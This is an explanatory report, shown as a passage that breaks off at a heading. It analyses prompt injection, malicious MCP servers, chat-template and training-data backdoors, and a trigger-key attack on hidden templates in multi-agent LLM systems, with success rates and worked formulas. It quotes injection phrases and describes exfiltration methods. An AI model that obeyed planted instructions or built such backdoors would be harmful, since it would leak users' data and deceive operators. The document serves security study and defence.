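# Prompt injection and compromised agents in multi-agent LLM systems

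## How a client agent splits a request among remote agents

In a multi-agent LLM system, several large language models (LLMs) share a job, each with its own instructions and tools. Each is an agent, meaning that the code around the model lets it act as well as write, for example by searching a database or sending an email. In a design that has become popular in industry (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, *OMNI-LEAK*, 2026), a client agent, which many papers call the orchestrator, receives the user's request, splits it, sends the parts to specialists and combines their results. These specialists are called remote agents, and another company may run them. The best-known attack on LLM agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to read text that it then follows as though its developer or user had written it. How far such an attack gets in a multi-agent system depends a good deal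 on which agent reads which text.

### One request, step by step

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) uses a travel assistant as an example. The user asks for flights from New York to Los Angeles next week, the rewards balance on an account, and nearby hotels.

The client agent first splits the request into segments, one for each subtask. Only the client and the user see the whole request. A segment can be unclear without the rest of the request. If the user asks for a "nearby" hotel and mentions Los Angeles elsewhere, a hotel agent that receives only the hotel segment cannot tell which city the user means. A careful client therefore rewrites segments or adds context, but any context it adds reveals a little more about the user to the remote agent.

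A router, which is a rule or model, then picks an agent for each segment. Here it sends the flight segment to a flight agent, the rewards segment to an account agent and the hotel segment to a hotel agent. According to Arif and colleagues, developers often build routers from keyword rules, lightweight classifiers or measures of semantic similarity. All of these depend on the segment's wording, so rewording a segment can change which agent receives it. Arif and colleagues' formal model therefore treats routing as probabilistic.

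The account agent places the segment in a template before passing it to its model. The template is fixed text that might include the model's role as an airline's account assistant, an instruction to look up balances with a certain tool, and a line introducing the customer's request. The system that Arif and colleagues built concatenates the template's text and the segment into one string. The client sees only the segment it sends and the reply it gets. The template, model and tools may be a supplier's trade secret.

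The model reads the joined string and writes text. If it needs the balance, it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and some arguments in a format that ordinary code can recognise and run. The code adds the result to what the model has already read, and the model continues, perhaps with another call. Naik and colleagues describe such an agent for company data. When someone asks which department Mark works in, the model turns the question into a database query, and the answer comes from the rows it returns. The database receives the query but none of the conversation.

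After the remote agents reply, the client's model reads their replies with the original request and writes one answer for the user. The flight agent receives no information about the rewards question. In the design that Naik and colleagues study, remote agents have no information that the others exist, which limits what a single compromised agent can do to the rest. But this isolation also prevents the flight agent from detecting misbehavior by the account agent. Only the client could detect it, and it would have to do so from the account agent's reply alone.

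### Stars, chains and graphs

A system's topology is the pattern of links between its agents. The travel assistant has a star topology, with the client at the center and each remote agent linked only to the client.

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. The flight agent might choose a Tuesday evening arrival and pass that to the hotel agent, which looks for rooms from Tuesday. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, allows branches and merges but no loops. The flight agent and the account agent could both send their outputs to the hotel agent, which would then look for rooms near the airport that the user can pay for in points. With more hops, more routing choices lie between a given piece of text and a given agent. Arif and colleagues found that their attack's success varied with the topology.

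In a chain, the hotel agent reads text from the flight agent that the client may never have looked at. In a star, the two agents have no direct link, but the same text can still reach the hotel agent if the client copies the flight agent's reply into the hotel segment. Naik and colleagues give a business example in which one agent pulls the records of clients with a certain subscription, another looks for trends in them, and a third emails a summary. One orchestrator directs all three, so the links form a star while the data moves as it would in a chain.

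### How agents find and call each other

Inside one company, a developer can write down the list of remote agents. Across companies, there is a standard called Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. AWS, Microsoft, Salesforce and others support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. The current version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026). The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts open agent standards, on 17 August. The software company MuleSoft supports version 1.0.0 in its connector of 2 November, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

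An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed path on its domain. The card lists the agent's name, description, skills, request addresses and login method. A client fetches the card, picks an address whose format it can handle and sends a message. Unless it can reply quickly, the remote agent opens a task with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for more input, and the client follows the task until it ends. A2A's designers assumed that the remote agent is opaque, as Ghumare explains, so the protocol gives the client no access to that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

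The protocol also doesn't specify how a client should choose an agent. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry of agents and describes a skill only by a name, some tags and a few example requests, with no fixed meaning. The client matches each segment to an agent using either the developer's own routing table or a model that reads the agents' cards, and a card with false claims can influence the model's choice.

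For tools, the counterpart is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, and an agent calls it by sending the name of a tool with its arguments. The current version came out on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. The March 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made it a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The application that hosts the model keeps the full history.

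A remote agent can look exactly like a tool to the client's model. For example, a developer registers a function for asking the hotel agent, with a short description and one text argument. When the model calls the function, code forwards the text to the hotel agent and returns the reply as the function's result. This is convenient, but the reply is prose that could be influenced by anything the hotel agent's model has read, which makes it harder to check than the number returned by a tool such as a currency converter.

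### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes adversarial instructions into the user's input. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a database record. Suppose the hotel agent fetches guest reviews, and one review contains a line telling AI assistants to report every other hotel as full. If the model obeys that line, the review's author has hijacked the agent, even though the user's input was harmless and the agent's owner is honest.

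Software engineers solved a similar problem in databases. A program can send a query with blanks and supply the values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. An LLM has no such separate channel. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's words and the guest review as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency the model learned from examples, not a rule enforced by its design.

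Attackers exploit this by imitating the structure. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted thousands of attacks by strategy. When they replayed successful attacks on a range of models, fake delimiters and fake user or assistant messages were among the most effective strategies, each working about 30% of the time. In the original contest, the most successful strategy was fake reasoning, which is text that imitates the model's private thoughts and concludes in favour of the harmful action.

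### How well single agents resist

The security company Gray Swan ran that contest, which was open to the public, with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one spot in one outside source, could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to provoke. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox carries the attack. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary. Nearly all the scenarios required this kind of concealment, because users tend to look only at the final answer.

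The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). These rates are low partly because every clumsy first try counts as an attempt. Participants still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The few attacks that succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

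Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for a single turn, since a real attacker would seldom see the conversation or know the tools' names. That is fair with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but a real attacker can also try again. Figures from February 2026, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, show how much repetition matters. In a coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. On a graphical interface without extra safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attack would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

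Resistance has improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection. Gray Swan has also repeated its competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

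The improvement varies widely across models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injection into compliance documents, found average attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for the older GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% for three small open-weight models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that put 19 models through 41,824 attack runs, likewise found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. This spread matters more than the best score in a multi-agent system, because a client that calls a remote agent through A2A does not learn which model the agent runs, and it may be one of the small ones.

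### What a test of one model leaves out

The travel assistant differs from Gray Swan's contest in three ways. In the contest, one model had access to the whole conversation, the entire attack appeared in one place, and the organisers wrote the scenario.

The client agent splits a request among remote agents, so no remote agent reads all of it, and an attack can also span several parts. Routing determines which model receives which text. The same sentence may do nothing to a flight agent but a great deal to an account agent, which can look up private records. An attack's success rate on either model alone is therefore of little use unless we also know how often the sentence reaches that model. An attacker who has tampered with a remote agent's template can also add a hidden template, which is extra text that the client cannot see and that no test of the bare model would include.

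Messages between agents can also hide where an instruction came from. In a single-agent test, the model reads the instruction inside a tool result, where it can see that the text is a guest review. The client agent may see the same instruction only after the hotel agent has restated it in its own words in an ordinary reply, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

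## Who the attackers are and what they control

The weakest attacker the travel assistant might face is the stranger who wrote that guest review, who can put a few sentences on one page and hope that an agent reads them. At the other extreme, an attacker might run several of the remote agents and control their replies. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, sorts attackers by where they start: outside the system, at the user's interface, inside it as one of the agents, or in shared parts such as the router. The survey warns that the starting position doesn't determine what an attacker can do. Two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can use its tools or influence where messages go.

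### From one planted review to a group of agents

The review's author usually can't see the user's request, the agent's instructions or the answer, so they may never learn whether the attack worked unless it makes the agent send something out. The victim is any user whose agent fetches the page. What the attacker gains depends on that agent's tools. If the hotel agent can only write text, the attacker gets it to give the user a false answer, perhaps one that steers a booking to the attacker's own hotel. If it can send messages, the attacker may get data, and if it can run code, they may get control of a machine.

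One planted message can be enough to steal data. In a demonstration for *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs connected the coding assistant Cursor to a WhatsApp account through a non-malicious MCP server, then sent that account a message. When the agent listed recent chats, it read instructions in the message to redirect its next outgoing message to the attacker's number and attach the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts. The planted message began with characters that imitated the end of a record in the tool's output, so that the rest would appear to be outside the message. The agent followed the instructions and leaked the contacts.

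A malicious user writes the entire request and reads the final answer, so they can try one wording after another. The victim is the company that runs the system, or the other customers whose records it holds. In the travel assistant, the obvious target is access to someone else's rewards account. Splitting the request hinders this attacker slightly, because the client may rewrite a segment before the account agent reads it, and the user never sees the rewritten version.

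An attacker who can alter one remote agent's template controls text that the agent's model receives with every segment, whoever the user is. Arif and colleagues study an attacker who can also write the query. This attacker can't change the model's weights, the client agent or the router, and so can't be sure that a given segment will reach the compromised agent. To get data out, the attacker also needs the model to put it in a reply or tool call that they can see. When the attacker is the user, they receive the reply directly, and the harm falls on whoever owns the records. To harm other users, the attacker must either write a hidden template that works on any request or get a trigger key, a harmless-looking string that activates the template, into those users' requests.

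A hostile provider runs the whole agent, so it doesn't need to trick the agent's model. It reads every segment the client sends, including any context the client added, and can reply with any text. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) assumes an attacker with the same freedom over replies. It also considers an attacker who knows which model the client runs, which can happen when a developer publishes the configuration. The provider of the hotel agent could leave out every hotel that doesn't pay it a commission, and neither the client nor the user could easily notice.

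How much this provider can read depends on the topology. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) covers systems in which each agent further splits the task it receives and passes parts to other agents. A malicious agent in such a system sees the user's original request, the skills that other agents advertise, and any intermediate results that reach it. In the travel assistant's star topology, the same provider would see one segment. Even in the decentralized system, it can't forge messages from other agents or change the links between them. But it may get an honest agent to carry out the harmful step, so that someone reading the logs would blame the wrong agent.

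Colluding agents can agree on a reply beforehand, which defeats a client who asks three hotel agents the same question and compares their answers. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026), the attacker uses prompt injection to control some of the agents in a discussion and tries to steer the group to a particular wrong answer. In principle, one person with a well-placed web page could therefore get several honest agents to repeat the same falsehood. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) studies members who try to delay or block any agreement while behaving like ordinary participants. The work on hop-by-hop delegation assumes that malicious agents can't collude, so its results don't cover attacks in which they do.

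Only an attacker who controls the client agent or the router could do more, because every segment passes through both. Yang and colleagues put this attacker in a separate category.

### Fourteen attack vectors on one system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, lists 14 attack vectors in four categories and gives a success rate for each. In its test system, six agents analyse financial documents. An orchestrator, which is the client agent, divides the work among the other five, which retrieve company filings, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. All six had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

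For each vector, Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attack texts and reworked the ones that failed in early rounds. They tested the texts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attempt counts as a success if the target agent does something outside its permitted scope. Each rate is the highest among the three models.

| Category | Vector | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection (19%) | Instruction override | User input contradicts the orchestrator's instructions | 22% |
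| | Role impersonation | User input imitates a system message | 18% |
| | Task hijacking | User input redefines the task midway | 16% |
| Indirect injection through tools (43%) | Document poisoning | A retrieved document contains instructions | 48% |
| | API response injection | Data from an outside service contains instructions | 44% |
| | Tool metadata poisoning | A tool's description contains instructions | 42% |
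| | Schema drift | New fields in a tool's output contain instructions | 38% |
| Injection between agents (31%) | Response poisoning | A compromised agent puts instructions in its output | 36% |
| | Format mimicry | An agent's output imitates a system message | 34% |
| | Context window pollution | Long replies push the receiver's own instructions out of view | 28% |
| | Delegation chain manipulation | An agent requests work from agents outside the planned path | 26% |
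| Cascading through the orchestrator (28%) | Routing manipulation | The orchestrator sends work to an unsuitable agent | 32% |
| | Result aggregation poisoning | A compromised agent's output corrupts the combined result | 28% |
| | Termination suppression | The orchestrator fails to stop a compromised workflow | 24% |

The average rate over all 14 vectors is about 31%. The orchestrator is the most exposed agent. It is listed as a target in nine vectors, although Paul and Nandy write eight. With only 50 attempts per vector, each rate could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction, so the order within a category means little. The gap between direct injection and injection through tools is large enough to take seriously, unlike the gap between the last two categories.

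The absolute numbers are probably too high for a system built today on strong models, because all three models date from 2024 and taking the worst of three pushes every rate up. In the study of compliance documents, injections succeeded against GPT-4o about five times as often as against Claude Sonnet 5. But a remote agent may well run a model no better than Llama 3.

A more serious difficulty is that Paul and Nandy's description of the attacker doesn't obviously fit response poisoning or result aggregation poisoning. They state that the attacker controls content that at least one agent processes but doesn't control the agents themselves, whereas both of these attacks start from an agent that is already compromised. The description does fit a person who plants a document or types a request.

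This has two possible explanations. An earlier injection may have hijacked the first agent, which fits the stated assumption, but then 36% may be the success rate of only the second step. If the first step was document poisoning, which succeeded 48% of the time, and the two steps were independent, the whole attack would succeed about 17% of the time. Alternatively, the first agent may have belonged to the attacker from the start. Then 36% is the success rate of the whole attack, but the attacker is a hostile provider, which the stated assumption excludes. Paul and Nandy don't make clear which of these they tested.

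The rates in the table, 31% for injection between agents and 43% for injection through tools, don't show which channel is more dangerous, because the attackers may have started with different access. The 43% comes mostly from attackers who only need to plant content, while some of the 31% may come from attackers who already have an agent inside the system.

### How a remote agent becomes compromised

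Paul and Nandy leave supply-chain attacks, which enter through components that developers reuse, for separate treatment, but other researchers have written a good deal about them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) counted 284 distinct attacks on AI agents across 98 sources. They classed 51 as attacks through reusable skills, packages and similar components, and only 18 as attacks that depend on agents interacting. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ from what criminals do. The counts are also imprecise, since two coders had produced 367 different attack records between them before reconciling their lists, and only 164 appeared on both.

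The simplest route is to publish something hostile from the start and wait for a developer to use it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a June 2026 case in which someone published a package called mcp-server-postgres on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The name imitates that of the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The attack did not require a model to read or obey anything, because installing the package ran a script that sent out details of the machine, including its name.

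The best-documented real attack was on users of Postmark, an email service. In September 2025 a developer copied Postmark's own MCP server from its public repository and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email the tool sent to an outside address. An agent that called the tool would learn only that the email had been sent. Postmark gave the same account in a security notice, and added that it had no involvement in the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before then.

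ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The fifteen clean versions therefore covered only two days. Koi presents the case as a lesson about tools that stay legitimate for months and then turn malicious, but the dates don't support that for this package.

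The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were together sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* gives 1,643 total downloads. Automated mirrors and scanners also download npm packages, so the true number of victims could be far lower than 300. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but that didn't remove it from machines where it was already running.

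A developer can keep the old code of postmark-mcp by pinning it to an old version, but the owner of a tool server hosted elsewhere can change what it sends at any time. Invariant Labs calls it a rug pull when the owner changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In the first part of the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs built a server with one tool, which returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless on the first launch, but from the second launch on it contained instructions about a different tool. Whenever the agent sent a WhatsApp message, it was to send it to the attacker's number and include earlier chats.

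The agent never had to call the fact tool, because its model reads every tool's description in advance. Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialog appeared to show only "Hi" because the stolen text lay far to the right, after a long run of spaces. This attack gave the server's owner the user's whole chat history, while the planted message had yielded only contacts. The researchers also found the planted message somewhat harder to get working. They suspect that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description.

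Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a similar attack with a trigger. The hostile tool description instructs the model to forward the conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears with valuable data, such as the format of an access key. MCP's rule that servers shouldn't read the whole conversation doesn't prevent this, because the model sends it.

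An attacker can also tamper with a model's packaging. Many open-weight models circulate as a single file containing the weights and a chat template, a small program that converts a conversation into the model's input format. The template runs on every call, before the model processes any input. An attacker can use it to insert the kind of text that a remote agent places around a segment, without the agent's owner noticing.

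*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did this with fewer than ten added lines. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the altered program puts the attacker's instructions ahead of the developer's. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Across 18 models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. In another test, it made models include the attacker's links more than 80% of the time. The researchers also used altered files in two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands, to leak credentials and plant malicious code.

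The attacker in this study only needs someone to download an altered model file, and never touches the weights, the training data or the victim's machines. This is plausible because model companies typically release full-size weights, and volunteers produce most of the compressed copies that people run. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The attack first affects the developer who downloads the file, then everyone who uses an agent built on it.

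The remaining route is a backdoor in the weights, a harmful behaviour that the model learned in training and shows only when a trigger appears. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on recorded examples of agents doing tasks. In the poisoned examples, a trigger appeared and the agent then sent the user's data to an outside server. On a retail customer service benchmark, 100 poisoned examples in a set of about 4,000 made the trained agent leak data in 97% of tasks. With 80 poisoned examples the rate was about 1%, and with 40 it was zero. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as cleanly trained ones, so a performance test would not have exposed them.

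Boisvert and colleagues then simulated a company that downloads a backdoored model and trains it further on clean data. The backdoor survived, and the leak rate stayed above 90% on a customer-service benchmark and at 100% on a web-browsing one. These starting models were heavily poisoned, with the attack in a quarter to a half of the training examples, and further training might remove a backdoor more easily if fewer examples were poisoned. Still, a company that buys or downloads a model can't count on its own training to remove a backdoor.

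Their third experiment makes it harder to rank attackers by power. Developers often gather training examples by letting a strong model browse websites and recording what it does. Boisvert and colleagues planted injections in pages that the strong model visited. It followed some of them, and the recordings went into the training set of a smaller model. This training raised the share of web tasks in which the smaller model followed the same injection from 41% to 92%, although only 2.3% of the examples carried the attack. An attacker who can only write on a web page could therefore make a lasting change to someone else's model, though they would need some luck, since they can't choose who collects training data from their page.

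### Attacks on real users

Only two of these cases, postmark-mcp and the fake Postgres server, put hostile code where strangers could install it. In the WhatsApp, altered chat template and poisoned training data cases, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. Much of this year's news also came from researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents that appeared within about ten days in July, all by research teams. In one of them, the company Manifold Security found that any extension in a user's browser could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. According to a sponsored article in SC Media this year, the best-known examples are still demonstrations, and no company has yet suffered a widely known, large-scale disaster from such an attack.

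Planted content is easier to count than compromised agents, because much of it sits on public web pages. The 32% rise in malicious attempts that SC Media mentions comes from *AI threats in the wild*, a study Google published on its security blog in April 2026. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then sorted the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Most early matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

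Most of what remained was mild. Some site owners had hidden jokes in their pages, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI tools to add context to their summaries, rank the owner's business above competitors, or leave the site alone. One page lured agents to a second page that never finishes loading. The researchers found only a few attempts to steal data, and the one they show came from a site's author running an experiment. They also found a command to delete all of the reader's files, which they considered unlikely to work.

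The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count for either month, so the rise could be a handful of pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, where an attacker can post without owning a site. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication. It reasons that agents have become more capable, and so more valuable as targets, and that automation has made attacks cheaper.

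In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases and checked every match by a partly manual procedure. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Such pages are therefore still rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for agents. However, a search for known phrases misses subtler injections, such as the fake reasoning that worked best in Gray Swan's contest, which may not contain any of those phrases.

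Khodayari and colleagues added two more sources and collected about 15,400 injections in total. More than half are meant to spoil an AI system's output, typically by telling it to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Thousands are defensive and are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, or to expose bots that fill in forms. About 1,500 promote a product, a source or a person, including 48 that recommend a job candidate to screening software. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets or system prompts. In the part of the data that came from the web archive, the site's operator had placed about 80% of the injections. Comments and similar posts by users, the closest match to the hostile guest review, made up less than 2%.

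Khodayari and colleagues tested these texts in 5,200 trials by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when code had stripped the page down to plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure remained. A client that hands a segment to another company's agent usually doesn't know how large the agent's model is or how the agent prepares the pages it reads.

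## How a trigger in the query activates a hidden template

An attacker who can write a query and alter one remote agent's template can split an attack between a trigger key in the query and a hidden template that reacts to it. Each part is meant to be harmless alone, so the attack works only if the system routes the key to the agent with the altered template. Arif and colleagues published this conjunctive attack in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

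### From the query to the compromised agent

In their model, the client agent splits the request by a fixed procedure, so the same request always produces the same segments. The attacker adds the key to exactly one segment, which in the travel assistant's case is the one that asks for the rewards balance. The router then chooses each segment's destination randomly and independently, so where the flight segment goes doesn't affect where the rewards segment goes.

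The attacker has altered the template of exactly one remote agent. That agent's prompt consists of a fixed header, the segment and the hidden template, which the attacker can put before the header, between the header and the segment, or after the segment. Arif and colleagues call the middle position "wrap", although the hidden text doesn't surround the segment in their formula.

The position of a hidden instruction can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, hid a conditional instruction in the prompt of a customised chatbot. Moving it from before the worked examples to after them cut the attack's success rate on Mistral from 92% to 52%, but raised the success rate of a different version of the attack on Claude 3 from 76% to 91%. They also found that more capable models tended to follow the hidden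 instruction more reliably. This makes sense, because a hidden template sits where the developer's instructions normally go.

Arif and colleagues write the activation condition as

$$\exists j:\ (k \in s_j) \wedge (a_j = a^{*}),$$

where $k$ is the key, $s_j$ is a segment, $a_j$ is the agent that receives it and $a^{*}$ is the compromised agent. In words, some segment contains the key, and that segment reaches the compromised agent. They call this condition necessary and sufficient, but their definition of the success rate also requires the template to take effect, since the model may ignore it. To check for this, they search the compromised agent's output for a reserved marker word that never appears in normal replies.

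The model also assumes that the key survives the split. A client that paraphrases each segment may drop the key even if no one has noticed the key. If paraphrasing removed the key half the time, the attack would succeed half as often.

### The routing formula with numbers

The probability that a segment $s$ reaches the compromised agent is

$$\Pr(a = a^{*} \mid s) = \min\{1,\ \alpha A(s) + \rho A(s)K(s)\}.$$

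$A(s)$ is 1 if the segment concerns the user's account and 0 otherwise, and $K(s)$ is 1 if the segment contains the key and 0 otherwise. The account affinity $\alpha$ is the usual probability that an account segment goes to the compromised agent. The routing bias $\rho$ is the extra probability that the key adds.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.6. An account segment without the key reaches the compromised agent with probability 0.2, and one with the key reaches it with probability 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. A flight segment never reaches it, even with the key, because $A(s)$ is 0, which makes both terms 0. If the hidden template then takes effect 90% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of trials. If the key had no influence on the router, the attack would succeed in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of trials.

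An attacker who is also the user can repeat the request. If the attempts were independent, three requests would give about a 98% chance of at least one success. In a chain, success is less likely because the key may have to get through several routing choices. If the key had a 0.8 chance of getting through each of two choices, it would arrive 64% of the time.

The formula is unrealistic because it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the honest agents, so a flight segment is as likely to go to the hotel agent as to the flight agent. An affinity of 0.2 is also low for a system with a single account agent, since a working router would send nearly every account segment to that agent. If $\alpha$ were 0.95, the attack would succeed in about 86% of trials without routing bias, and the bias could add less than five percentage points. Routing bias therefore matters most when several agents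 could take the same segment, for example when a client chooses among competing providers.

### Four test conditions

Arif and colleagues test each configuration with neither part present (clean), with the key only, with the template only, and with both. The table gives the success rates expected from the numbers above, with one column for a hidden template that needs the key and another for one that takes effect on any segment.

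| Condition | Account segment reaches the agent | Success if the template needs the key | Success if the template ignores the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Key only | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Template only | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| Both | 80% | 72% | 72% |

The other conditions help to rule out alternative explanations for a high success rate with both parts present. Successes in the clean condition would mean the marker appears by accident. Successes with the key alone would mean the key is an ordinary direct injection, which a filter on the user's input might catch. Successes with the template alone would mean the agent misbehaves on ordinary requests, which the client could discover by testing it.

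The last column shows a weakness in the comparison. The key quadruples the chance that the segment reaches the compromised agent, so even a template that ignored the key would succeed four times as often in the "both" condition as alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the routing bias to zero or by counting only the segments that arrived. When Arif and colleagues ran trials with zero bias, the two parts together still succeeded far more often than the template alone, so the template's effect does depend on the key.

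Arif and colleagues' appendix also gives a stricter rule for success, which requires the key to be present. A template alone could never meet that rule, but they report a few successes in the template-only condition, so they must have counted the marker by itself there.

### How the optimisation works

The attacker has to decide which segment gets the key and where the hidden template goes. Arif and colleagues add the routing bias as a third variable. Gradient descent, the usual method for such problems, changes each variable slightly in the direction that improves the result. That doesn't work directly on a real multi-agent system, because the attacker can't see inside the models or the router. The attacker also can't move the key gradually from the flight segment to the account segment, since it has to go in one or the other.

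Arif and colleagues therefore optimise a simpler formula, in which estimated success is the probability of arrival times the probability of activation:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}} = P_{\text{arrive}} \times P_{\text{activate}}, \qquad P_{\text{arrive}} = \rho \sum_i p_i a_i, \qquad P_{\text{activate}} = \sum_\tau q_\tau e_\tau.$$

Here, $p_i$ is the probability of putting the key in segment $i$, and $a_i$ is that segment's affinity with the compromised agent, now a number between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing template position $\tau$ is $q_\tau$, and $e_\tau$ is that position's estimated effectiveness.

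For example, suppose the flight, account and hotel segments have affinities of 0, 1 and 0, and the three template positions have effectiveness 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. If the attacker starts with equal probabilities across segments and positions and a routing bias of 0.5, the probability of arrival is 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17, and the probability of activation is 0.6, the average of the three positions. The estimated success rate is the product, 10%. If the attacker moves all the probability to the account segment and the best template position, and raises the routing bias to 0.8, the estimated success rate rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

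The probabilities $p_i$ and $q_\tau$ allow the attacker to use gradients. Arif and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, which gives each option an adjustable score, adds random noise and converts the results into weights that sum to one. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weights are spread, and the optimiser lowers it over time so that most of the weight ends up on one option. Finally, the attacker takes the segment and template position with the highest weights and tries them on the real system.

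The full objective also has terms that penalise a large routing bias and putting the key in segments unrelated to the account, and that reward keeping several options open during the search. Arif and colleagues describe another term as favouring effective template positions, but they add it to a quantity that the optimiser minimises, so it lowers effectiveness.

For this problem, an attacker could reach the algorithm's answer without running it, by putting the key in the account segment and trying the three template positions in turn. The best segment for the key is the one with the highest affinity. With the placements fixed, the objective is linear in $\rho$, so the best $\rho$ is 1 if the gain in arrival outweighs the penalty and 0 otherwise. Finding the best template position would require testing it on a model, but no step of the published algorithm queries one, and Arif and colleagues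 describe no earlier measurements that would supply the effectiveness values.

The simpler formula also leaves out the account affinity $\alpha$. With zero routing bias, it gives a zero probability that the key arrives, whereas the routing formula gives 0.2. Arif and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between the estimate and measured success across nine combinations of topology and routing bias. But they calculated the estimate for this check by multiplying the measured arrival rate by the measured activation rate among segments that had arrived. By the definition of conditional probability, that product is the success rate itself, so the close match doesn't show that the optimiser's own estimates are accurate.

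### Whether the attacker chooses the routing bias

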